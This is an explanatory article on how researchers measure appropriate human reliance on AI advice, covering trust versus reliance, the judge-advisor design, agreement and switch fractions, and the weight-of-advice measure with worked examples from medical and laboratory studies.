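# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice

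## What does it mean to rely appropriately on AI advice?

Appropriate reliance on AI advice means following an artificial intelligence (AI) system's suggestion when that is the better choice, and not otherwise. The idea developed in research on automation such as autopilots and alarms. Researchers now apply it to systems that suggest a diagnosis, an estimate or a decision and leave the final choice to a person. That person can accept wrong advice or reject right advice, and psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have devised measures of both mistakes. These measures sometimes give different results, partly because researchers mean different things by "appropriate".

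A recent pathology experiment gives an idea of what such a measure needs. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a wrong estimate in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

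For any one of those 38, a researcher can say that the expert relied too much on the AI only by knowing the expert's unaided answer, the AI's advice, the expert's final answer and the correct answer. Without the unaided answer, the researcher can't rule out that the expert would have made the same mistake alone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half could see its real recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Because the physicians were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that wrong advice does harm. But comparing the two groups doesn't show which physicians gave up a right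 diagnosis and which would have missed it anyway. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so a researcher also has to record whether each person saw the advice.

Even the fuller pathology record leaves room for doubt. An expert who puts an image at 27% one day might put it at 23% two weeks later without any advice, so some of the 67 crossings could be drift of that kind. Although the experts gave up 38 right answers, their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a ten-second countdown.

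### Trust and reliance

Most researchers distinguish trusting an AI from relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case the expert acting on the AI's advice. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust comes early in that chain and reliance comes at the end, so workload, self-confidence and the effort of using a machine can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

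So trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. A doctor may also rely on an AI without trusting it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied nine radiologists as they searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding that the AI had flagged, even if they personally doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. The researchers did not observe them doing this, but a doctor who did would show little trust on a questionnaire, while the patient files would show reliance.

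Confusing trust with reliance makes results look contradictory when they may not be. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments that set out to measure how explaining an algorithm's output affects users' trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the algorithm's prediction, and found that explanations made this more frequent. Cheng and colleagues surveyed people and found that explanations didn't change their trust scores. Both findings can be right if the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. The tasks also differed, since Lai and Tan's involved spotting fake hotel reviews and Cheng and colleagues' involved understanding university admissions.

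The term "deference" is also useful for describing everyday reliance, where a person lets the AI's answer replace their own judgement.

### Misuse and disuse

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance go back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how people work with automation. They call over-reliance "misuse", which occurs when operators stop monitoring the machine properly or let it bias their decisions. They call neglect or underuse "disuse", and trace much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without allowing for how rare the danger is, so most alarms are false and operators learn to ignore them.

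Lee and See's review gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automatic navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related term, automation bias, for the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

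The meaning shifted a little when researchers applied these ideas to advice instead of machines. Misuse had described how someone dealt with a device over hours or years. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) apply over-reliance and under-reliance to single answers. They define over-reliance as dropping a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Over-reliance can still have the older sense too, of following advice more often than is best overall.

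The same people can over-rely on AI in one sense and under-rely on it in the other. Rosbach and colleagues' experts over-relied 38 times in the single-answer sense. But the researchers had the impression that the experts were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the AI was correct, so they may have followed the AI too little over the whole set of images.

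### The judge-advisor design

Most laboratory evidence on reliance comes from one kind of experiment. A participant, the "judge", sees a problem and answers it alone, often with a confidence rating. The "advisor" then gives an answer. The judge alone decides on a final answer, which may be the original one, the advisor's or something in between. The researcher then compares all three answers with the correct one.

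The design comes from research in which both parties were human. Researchers usually trace it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people’s advice*, used the same sequence to measure how much weight people gave each opinion, and found that they tended to favour their own and that more knowledgeable people discounted the advice more heavily. An AI system can take the advisor's place without changing the rest of the procedure. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, for instance, participants read a hotel review, judged it genuine or fake and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could revise their own.

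This sequence has become the standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it and four showed the advice together with the problem (some did both). Their sample somewhat exaggerates how common the sequence is, because they included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and several of those measures cannot be calculated without an initial answer. The need for an initial answer also explains the design's success. If a final answer matches the advice, only the initial answer can show whether the advice changed anything.

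Outside the laboratory, people seldom commit to an answer before looking at what the AI suggests, so a study that requires them to do so differs from ordinary use. Kim and colleagues instead told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself, and had them read the same scan without the AI in a separate session at least four weeks earlier or later. This avoids making anyone commit to an answer just before seeing the advice, but the gap between sessions allows the same drift that makes the pathology figures hard to interpret. Asking for both answers within minutes removes most of the drift, but it also makes everybody think the problem through first, and someone who has just done so may be harder to persuade than an ordinary user.

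### Right in each case, or best on average

Even with the complete record, a researcher could judge reliance by either of two standards. On the case-by-case standard, reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. On the other, it is appropriate when the person's general policy gives the best results on average, given what they could know. Schemmer and colleagues trace this second standard to research on automation. They cite an example from Wang and colleagues (2008), in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a human 50%. Always relying on the machine is then appropriate, although it means following an error one time in a hundred.

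An invented example shows where the standards differ. A doctor and an AI system each give a yes-or-no answer on 100 scans. The doctor alone is right on 70 and the AI on 90, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 34 scans, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If nothing about a scan, including the doctor's own confidence, hints at which 27, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and get 90 right. Ignoring the AI on ten scans picked at random from the full set would mean getting about seven of them right instead of nine. Yet the doctor who always follows the AI gives up seven right answers, and the case-by-case standard counts each one as over-reliance. Even a careful doctor could not have avoided these errors without losing more right answers on other scans.

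Errors are often less random than that. Say that eight of the AI's ten mistakes fall on ten blurred scans, where the doctor is right as often as usual. A doctor who notices this can follow the AI on the 90 clear scans and get 88 right, then ignore it on the blurred ones and get seven right, for a total of 95. Discrimination means telling when the advice is better than one's own answer and when it is worse. It is only possible when errors have a pattern that someone can detect.

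Whether readers can detect an AI's error depends on their experience. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI sometimes flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 such spots as certainly clear without the AI, but only seven with it. The most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both with and without the AI. Each group had only three readers, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that an error that looks random to a trainee can be obvious to a specialist.

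Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on what people have had the chance to learn about the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the supposed AI was right on the first ten images, to establish its credibility, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. That error rate is alarming, but it is less clear that the radiologists were at fault, because the experimenters had deliberately given them reason to trust the system.

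Researchers disagree about which standard defines appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reject blanket acceptance even of a highly accurate system, because its users may score well but are merely complying. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an advisor talked a person out of a right answer or the person would have failed alone. Both points seem to be fair reasons to count the cases, but they are weaker reasons to blame the person, since in the first version of the doctor's example every alternative to compliance produces more wrong diagnoses. The case-by-case count records what happened, while the average standard is the better guide to whether the person should have acted differently. Anyone who reports over-reliance therefore needs to say which standard they used.

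The doctor who scores 95 has also reached what researchers call complementary performance, meaning that person and AI together do better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues make this their test of appropriate reliance: reliance is appropriate if *P*(together) > max(*P*(person), *P*(AI)), where *P* is a measure of performance such as accuracy. They consider only tasks in which a good share of the errors have a pattern. This restriction is necessary because, when errors have no pattern, the best possible policy only equals the better of the person and the AI alone, so a person who did everything right would fail the test.

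Complementary performance is hard to achieve in practice. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw explanations of the AI's verdicts were right 53.9% of the time alone and 56.3% with the AI, a gain too small to establish complementary performance statistically. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them, which let them observe enough responses to wrong advice. This also changed the best policy, because always following the AI is sensible when it is 86% accurate but would have scored 50% on these reviews. Physicians also fell short in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which doctors who used a language model did worse than the model alone.

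All of these results rest on people's choices, measured by their answers before and after advice. Researchers also ask about attitudes, such as how far someone agrees that "the AI is trustworthy", but these bear more directly on trust than on reliance. The third kind of evidence is records of real use, such as chat logs and hospital files. Nobody set up the problems in these records, and the person's unaided answer is usually missing. Research on human advice was already divided similarly. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, sorted 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found two distinct literatures, one of laboratory experiments and one of observations inside organisations.

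## How can following advice be told apart from merely agreeing with it?

The easiest way to measure reliance is to count how often people's final answers match the advice. This is the agreement fraction:

*agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers*

A researcher can calculate it from any record that contains the advice and the decision, with no need for an unaided answer. But agreement fails to separate people who rely on the AI from people who simply share its judgement, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Some researchers therefore use the switch fraction, which counts only the cases where the person and the AI began with different answers:

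*switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the initial answer differed from the advice*

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, calculated both fractions in an experiment with 249 people. Participants answered logic questions with four options, saw the AI's choice and then answered again. With four options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so some switches replace one wrong answer with another. This can't happen on yes-or-no questions, which makes the fractions simpler to calculate.

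### Why agreement overstates influence

Suppose a person is right on a share *p* of yes-or-no questions and an AI on a share *q*, and their errors are independent. Even if the person never sees the advice, their answers will match on this share of the questions:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A person and an AI can give the same answer without the person following any advice, because both may be right or both may be wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers and their errors are independent. If the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, they match on 56% of questions. If the person improves to 90%, they match on 74%, and if the AI then improves to 95%, they match on 86%. As long as both do better than a coin toss, more accuracy on either side raises agreement. An experiment could therefore find that experts agree with the AI more than novices do, or that people agree more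 with a new model than with an old one, even if willingness to follow advice were the same.

Agreement is also high when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI flagged only 11% of the findings as present, and the form started with "no" selected for every one. A radiologist who left the form untouched would therefore have agreed with the AI 89% of the time.

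That happens to be the agreement fraction of the eight radiologists who recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's. But they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they switched in only about 5% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. This low switch fraction shows that they almost ignored the advice, even though their agreement fraction makes them look highly reliant. They may have had some reason to ignore it, since only about half of the findings the AI flagged were really there.

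### Two readers with identical scores

The switch fraction also has a limitation, as an invented example shows. Two readers, A and B, and an AI system each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Without advice, each reader is right on 60 cases and the AI on 80, and each reader disagrees with the AI on 40. A and B then respond differently to the AI's advice.

| Before the advice | Cases | Reader A switches | Reader B switches |
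|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| Only the reader right | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **24** | **24** |

Both readers switch in 24 of the 40 disagreements, so each has a switch fraction of 60%. Both also have an agreement fraction of 84%, because they agree with the AI in those 24 cases and in the 60 where they agreed from the start. On yes-or-no questions, if nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, one fraction follows from the other:

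*agreement fraction = initial agreement + (initial disagreement × switch fraction)*

Here that is 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.84. Most of the 84% was there before either reader saw any advice.

Yet A finishes with 72 right answers (50 + 18 + 4) and B with 80 (50 + 22 + 8). A switches in 60% of disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong, as if choosing at random when to switch. B switches in 73% of disagreements when the AI is right and in 20% when it is wrong. The switch fraction measures how often people switch, but not whether they do so when the AI is right. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis left studies that measured only agreement or switching out of their review of appropriate reliance. Telling A from B requires counting the 30 disagreements where the AI is right separately from the 10 where it is wrong, as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do.

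A single switch fraction can also combine very different rates in real data. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one part of the experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched in 43.58% of these conflicts. The reported breakdown works out to about 59% when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong, so these participants behaved more like B than like A.

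### What a switch can still hide

Switching to the AI's answer is better evidence of influence than merely matching it, but people also change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the advice. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question and then guesses again will pick the AI's answer half the time on the second guess. Someone else may look again and notice a detail they had missed.

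Fogliato and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how common such second thoughts are. Of the radiologists' 70 changes, 65 were switches to the AI's answer. The other five were switches away from an AI answer the radiologist had first agreed with, so the advice is unlikely to have prompted them. The radiologists and the AI initially agreed on roughly 9,000 findings, so second thoughts were very rare in those cases. They could be more common where the two disagreed, because disagreements tend to arise on harder cases, where people are probably more likely to reconsider.

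Low initial confidence causes a related problem. A person with only a faint preference for one answer may drop it after weak advice, or after none. A high switch fraction can then reflect hard questions more than a persuasive advisor. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that every ten extra percentage points of initial confidence cut the odds of a switch by about 11%. For their main test they deliberately picked questions on which each participant felt unsure, so they needed an estimate of how much switching to expect by chance. For a question with two options, they used

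*chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2*

where *c* is the person's confidence in the initial answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. One way to understand the formula is to imagine that the person knows the answer with probability *c* and otherwise guesses afresh. Fresh guesses happen with probability 1 − *c*, and half of them land on the other option. A person who is certain never switches by chance, and one who has no idea switches half the time.

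Suppose that readers A and B had an average confidence of 0.2 in their initial answers on the 40 disagreements. The formula gives (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, so we would expect 16 switches by chance. They made 24, which leaves eight to attribute to the advice. If their average confidence had been 0.8, we would expect four switches by chance, leaving 20. The same switch fraction of 60% is therefore stronger evidence of influence when people were more confident in their initial answers.

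The correction assumes that people who are unsure guess afresh when asked again, but many probably just repeat their first answer. The formula overestimates how often these people would switch by chance, and so underestimates the influence of the advice. It also assumes that confidence ratings are accurate. A more reliable method is to have a control group answer every question twice without advice and count how often they change their answers.

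Even with corrections of this kind, the switch fraction leaves out the 60 cases in the 100-case example where reader and AI agreed from the start, although advice can matter there too. One participant in Fogliato and colleagues' study wrote that the AI was very helpful for reinforcing confidence. A reader who feels more confident might skip a further check, and the switch fraction would not measure that effect because the answer stays the same.

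### Showing the advice at once or asking for an answer first

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes four ways to time advice: showing it with the problem, showing it after the person has answered, providing it on request, and showing it after a delay. Most research on how timing affects reliance compares the first two, called "advice-first" and "answer-first" below.

The answer-first order is the judge-advisor design. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes as a basic assumption that researchers have access to the person's own prediction, partly because they need it to calculate how well the best possible combination of human and AI judgement would perform. The advice-first order doesn't give researchers this prediction, but they can still estimate the average influence of the advice by comparing people who saw it with people who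 didn't.

Fogliato and colleagues used another method to estimate how much advice changes people's answers. Their AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red flag beside those that scored at least 60%. Findings just below this threshold should look much like those just above it, so if readers report the flagged ones far more often, the flag has probably influenced them. The 11 radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. For the eight who answered before seeing the advice, the shares were 25% and 40%. Because these eight revised hardly any answers, much of their 15-point rise probably came from real differences between the two sets of findings. The rise was 13 points larger in the group that saw the advice from the start, and this difference is a better guide to the flag's extra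 effect on that group than its full 28-point rise. The method estimates the average effect of a flag but can't identify which answers the flag changed.

Agreement is also hard to interpret when people request advice, because they choose when to see it. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 participants could ask for the AI's verdict on a pair of faces, and did so on 26.51% of trials. They agreed with requested verdicts more often than with verdicts that appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, and unsure people are easier to sway, so the difference doesn't show that a request button makes people more trusting.

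### Does asking first change the behaviour being measured?

An initial answer is only a neutral baseline if giving it doesn't affect how people treat the advice. *Who Goes First?* was an early test of this with professionals. Radiologists who saw the advice at once reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. To see whether the extra agreement was helpful, Fogliato and colleagues looked at the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. When the AI was right about these, the advice-first group was 96% accurate and the answer-first group 94%. When it was wrong, the advice-first group was 62% accurate and the answer-first group 66%. Asking for an answer first seems to have made people a little less likely to follow the AI in both situations, but with only 19 radiologists, these differences are too small to be conclusive.

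The answer-first group also found the AI useful on 17% of images, against 36% for the advice-first group. This gap could also be due to chance, but it is consistent with how few changes the answer-first group made. Someone who has just worked through 33 findings may be reluctant to reconsider them. Fogliato and colleagues summarize earlier experiments with lay participants as mixed. Green and Chen found that answering first slightly improved people's predictions, Fogliato and two other colleagues detected no difference, and Buçinca and colleagues found that it made people less likely to rely on wrong advice.

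A larger experiment found a much bigger effect. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer before seeing an AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. Each participant read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched the choices of an expert panel, and half contained a deliberate error.

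When the recommendation was misleading, the answer-first group copied both its plan and its reason 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the advice-first group. The answer-first group got both parts right in 53.5% of these cases, and the advice-first group in 37.3%. With good recommendations the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. If other tasks work the same way, answer-first experiments will seriously understate how often ordinary users follow wrong advice, because they usually see the advice before committing to an answer.

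Yan's figures also show how much we can exaggerate the AI's influence by counting every final answer that matches its advice. In the answer-first group, participants dropped a right answer after misleading advice in only 10.3% of cases. Most of the 25.8% who ended up with the AI's wrong answer must therefore have been wrong before they saw the advice. Some had already given the same wrong answer as the AI, and others may have switched to it from a different wrong answer.

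The experiment shows that the two procedures led to different behaviour, but not why. Working out an answer may have helped participants spot flaws in the recommendation, or they may just have been reluctant to change an answer they had recorded. The procedures also differed in that only the advice-first group had to reread each scenario before the final answer.

Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment points in the opposite direction, though this depends on how over-reliance is counted. Each participant judged 40 pairs of faces with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, 40 with the verdict appearing only after a conflicting answer, and 40 without help. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. If over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict that appeared on the screen, asking participants to answer first seems to have cut it by more than half, from 2.12% of all answers in the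 advice-first condition to 0.9% in the answer-first condition.

But in a further 1.92% of answers in the answer-first condition, the participant's initial answer already matched the AI's mistake, so no verdict appeared. With these included, people ended up agreeing with a wrong AI in 2.82% of answers, compared with 2.12% in the advice-first condition. This comparison is fairer because the 2.12% also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. It shows that answering first made people significantly more likely to end up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. Answering first also made them more likely to end up with the AI's answer when it was right, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

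This result may differ from Yan's for several reasons. A verdict that appears only when it contradicts someone may prompt a more serious second look than advice that appears every time. The face-matching AI was also right far more often than the teachers' AI, so each participant saw only three wrong verdicts per condition. Asking for an initial answer can evidently increase or decrease reliance, so a switch fraction from an answer-first experiment may not hold for people who see the advice straight away. Researchers can check this for their own task by randomly assigning people to answer before seeing the advice, to see it straight away, or to get no advice, as Yan did. Differences in the groups' final answers then show the average effect of the advice under each order, and the initial answers show who changed their mind.

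## How is partial use of numerical advice measured?

The agreement and switch fractions treat following advice as all or nothing. Someone estimating a price, a date or a percentage can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)*

Suppose a person first estimates 200, receives advice of 300 and settles on 240. They have moved 40 of the 100 units towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. Staying at 200 would give a weight of 0, and adopting 300 would give 1. The final estimate is a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate: 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240.

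### From human advisors to algorithms

The measure comes from research on human advice. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgement task and then offered them advice. People moved about 20–30% of the way towards it. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. People also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a wish to share responsibility. Giving advice some weight therefore doesn't prove that someone expects it to make them more accurate.

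Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion "egocentric discounting". Yaniv later measured it by asking 30 students for the dates of historical events and then showing them other students' estimates, drawn at random. The average weight on the advice was 0.27. Yaniv attributed this to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's.

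Because the correct dates were known, Yaniv could also work out which weights would have been best. In a sample question about the opening of the Suez Canal, the initial estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 36 ÷ 75 = 0.48 would have given the right year. Across all the questions, the best weight averaged 0.44, well above the 0.27 that students gave. The advice still cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Adding 0.17 to every weight, which would have brought the average up to 0.44, would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%.

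Later experiments found similar averages. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The age and gender of the people taking the advice made no detectable difference.

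Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used weight of advice to compare how much people rely on algorithms and on human advisors. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

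The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). It appeared again when Logg and colleagues repeated the photograph task with a new sample, largely of students (0.50 and 0.35). A group of 119 researchers who study judgement and decision-making tried to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

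Since the advice was identical, the label must have caused the difference. Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that people may have taken "algorithm" as a sign of quality, in which case describing a skilled human might have worked as well. The participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it err. The preference also didn't extend to 70 national security professionals who made estimates and forecasts. They gave little weight to advice from either source, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

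Scharowski and colleagues note that some researchers who study explanations of AI have used the weight of advice as an objective measure of trust, although it measures reliance.

### When the ratio breaks down

If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers have to leave these cases out, just as the switch fraction leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

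Initial estimates close to the advice cause more trouble, because dividing by a small number exaggerates small changes. A person who moves from 200 to 212 after advice of 300 has a weight of 0.12. Another who moves from 298 to 310 after the same advice also changes their estimate by 12, but has a weight of 12 ÷ 2 = 6. If the second person had moved down to 290 instead, their weight would have been −4.

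An experiment with a language model produced a more extreme value. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked people to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, then showed them advice from GPT-4o. One participant started at 600, received advice of 544 and finished at 4,480. The weight for that answer is (4,480 − 600) ÷ (544 − 600), or about −69.3. If the other 99 answers in a set of 100 had a weight of 0.5, this one would lower the average to about −0.2.

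Researchers handle weights below 0 or above 1 in different ways. Logg and colleagues changed any weight above 1 to 1 and any weight below 0 to 0. Bo and colleagues dropped weights with an absolute value above 5. Yaniv considered the weight well defined only when the final estimate lay between the initial estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of cases in his first study.

Each of these rules can discard real behaviour. A person who overshoots the advice may have concluded that their first estimate was badly wrong, and one who moves away from it may distrust the advisor. Changing values to 0 or 1 can also make reliance appear where there was none. For example, someone who starts at 200 and ignores advice of 220 might, on second thoughts, be equally likely to say 190 or 210. Their weights are −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average 0. If a researcher changes the −0.5 to 0, the average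 becomes 0.25, as if the person had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. If the advice were 300, the same revisions would average only 0.05 after the negative weight was changed to 0.

In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose replacing the ratio with a regression, which estimates the weight from many answers together. In a simple version, the researcher finds the single weight that, multiplied by each person's initial distance from the advice, best predicts how far they move. The person who went from 200 to 240 after advice of 300 has a weight of 0.4, and the one who went from 298 to 310 has a weight of 6, so the average is 3.2. The regression gives 0.40, because an answer that began only two units from the advice gives little information about how far people move and so has little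 effect on the estimate. This solves the problem of near-matches, but a wild answer such as 4,480 can still distort the result.

Distance also matters because people may treat distant advice differently. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable students showed no clear decline. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes a similar decline in experiments by Minson and colleagues, but Logg and colleagues found no sign of one in their photograph task. Where distance has an effect, two groups can have different average weights just because one started further from the advice.

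### Averaging or choosing

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway towards the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half adopted it completely. Suppose again that the initial estimate is 200 and the advice is 300. If the truth is 250, everyone in the first group is exactly right and everyone in the second is wrong by 50. If the truth is 300, both groups are wrong by 50 on average, but in the second group half the people are exactly right and half are wrong by 100.

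Real data contain a mixture of the two. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarizes four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009). People chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of cases, took a plain average in about 20%, and presumably weighted the estimates unequally in the rest. Yaniv's average weight of 0.27 was also far from typical of individual answers. The weight was about 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and 0.7 or more in 22%.

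Bo and colleagues' bean-jar results show how much depends on where a researcher draws the line. They left out cases where the initial estimate was already close to the advice, and then counted reliance by three different rules. If any move of more than 1% of the distance counted, people relied on the advice in 79.7% of cases. If they had to go more than halfway, the figure was 60.7%, and if they had to adopt the advice almost completely, it was 32.7%. Subtracting these figures gives the full spread:

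| Response to the advice | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Stayed put or moved away | 20.3% |
| Moved up to halfway | 19.0% |
| Moved more than halfway, but not all the way | 28.0% |
| Adopted the advice almost exactly, or overshot it | 32.7% |

A spread like this is more informative than a mean, but it can't show whether some people always average while others always choose. Each participant estimated only two jars, so someone who ignored the advice on one and adopted it on the other might have been choosing carefully or just inconsistent.

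As Bednarik and Schultze describe Soll and Larrick's analysis, choosing one estimate is better than averaging the two when one party is much more accurate and the difference is easy to detect. In most other situations averaging does better, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### How much weight would be best?

Good advice deserves a high weight, so a high weight alone doesn't show over-reliance. The weight that gives the most accurate estimates on average depends on how large the person's and the AI's errors tend to be, and on whether the two tend to make the same errors.

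Let *s*<sub>J</sub> be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors, *s*<sub>A</sub> the spread of the AI's errors and *r* the correlation between them. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low overall. If the person gives the advice a weight *w*, the final error is (1 − *w*) times the person's error plus *w* times the AI's error. The average squared error is then

(1 − *w*)²*s*<sub>J</sub>² + *w*²*s*<sub>A</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r s*<sub>J</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub>

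and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

*best weight* = (*s*<sub>J</sub>² − *r s*<sub>J</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (*s*<sub>J</sub>² + *s*<sub>A</sub>² − 2*r s*<sub>J</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub>)

| Spread of person's errors | Spread of AI's errors | Correlation | Best weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
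| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |

A weight of 0.5 is ideal in the first row, too low in the next three and too high in the last. In the second row, the AI is more accurate than the person, but the person's independent estimate still helps cancel some of the AI's errors. The best combination has an error spread of about 8.9, compared with 10 for the AI alone. When the correlation rises to 0.5, the person's estimate adds nothing useful, so it is best to adopt the advice completely.

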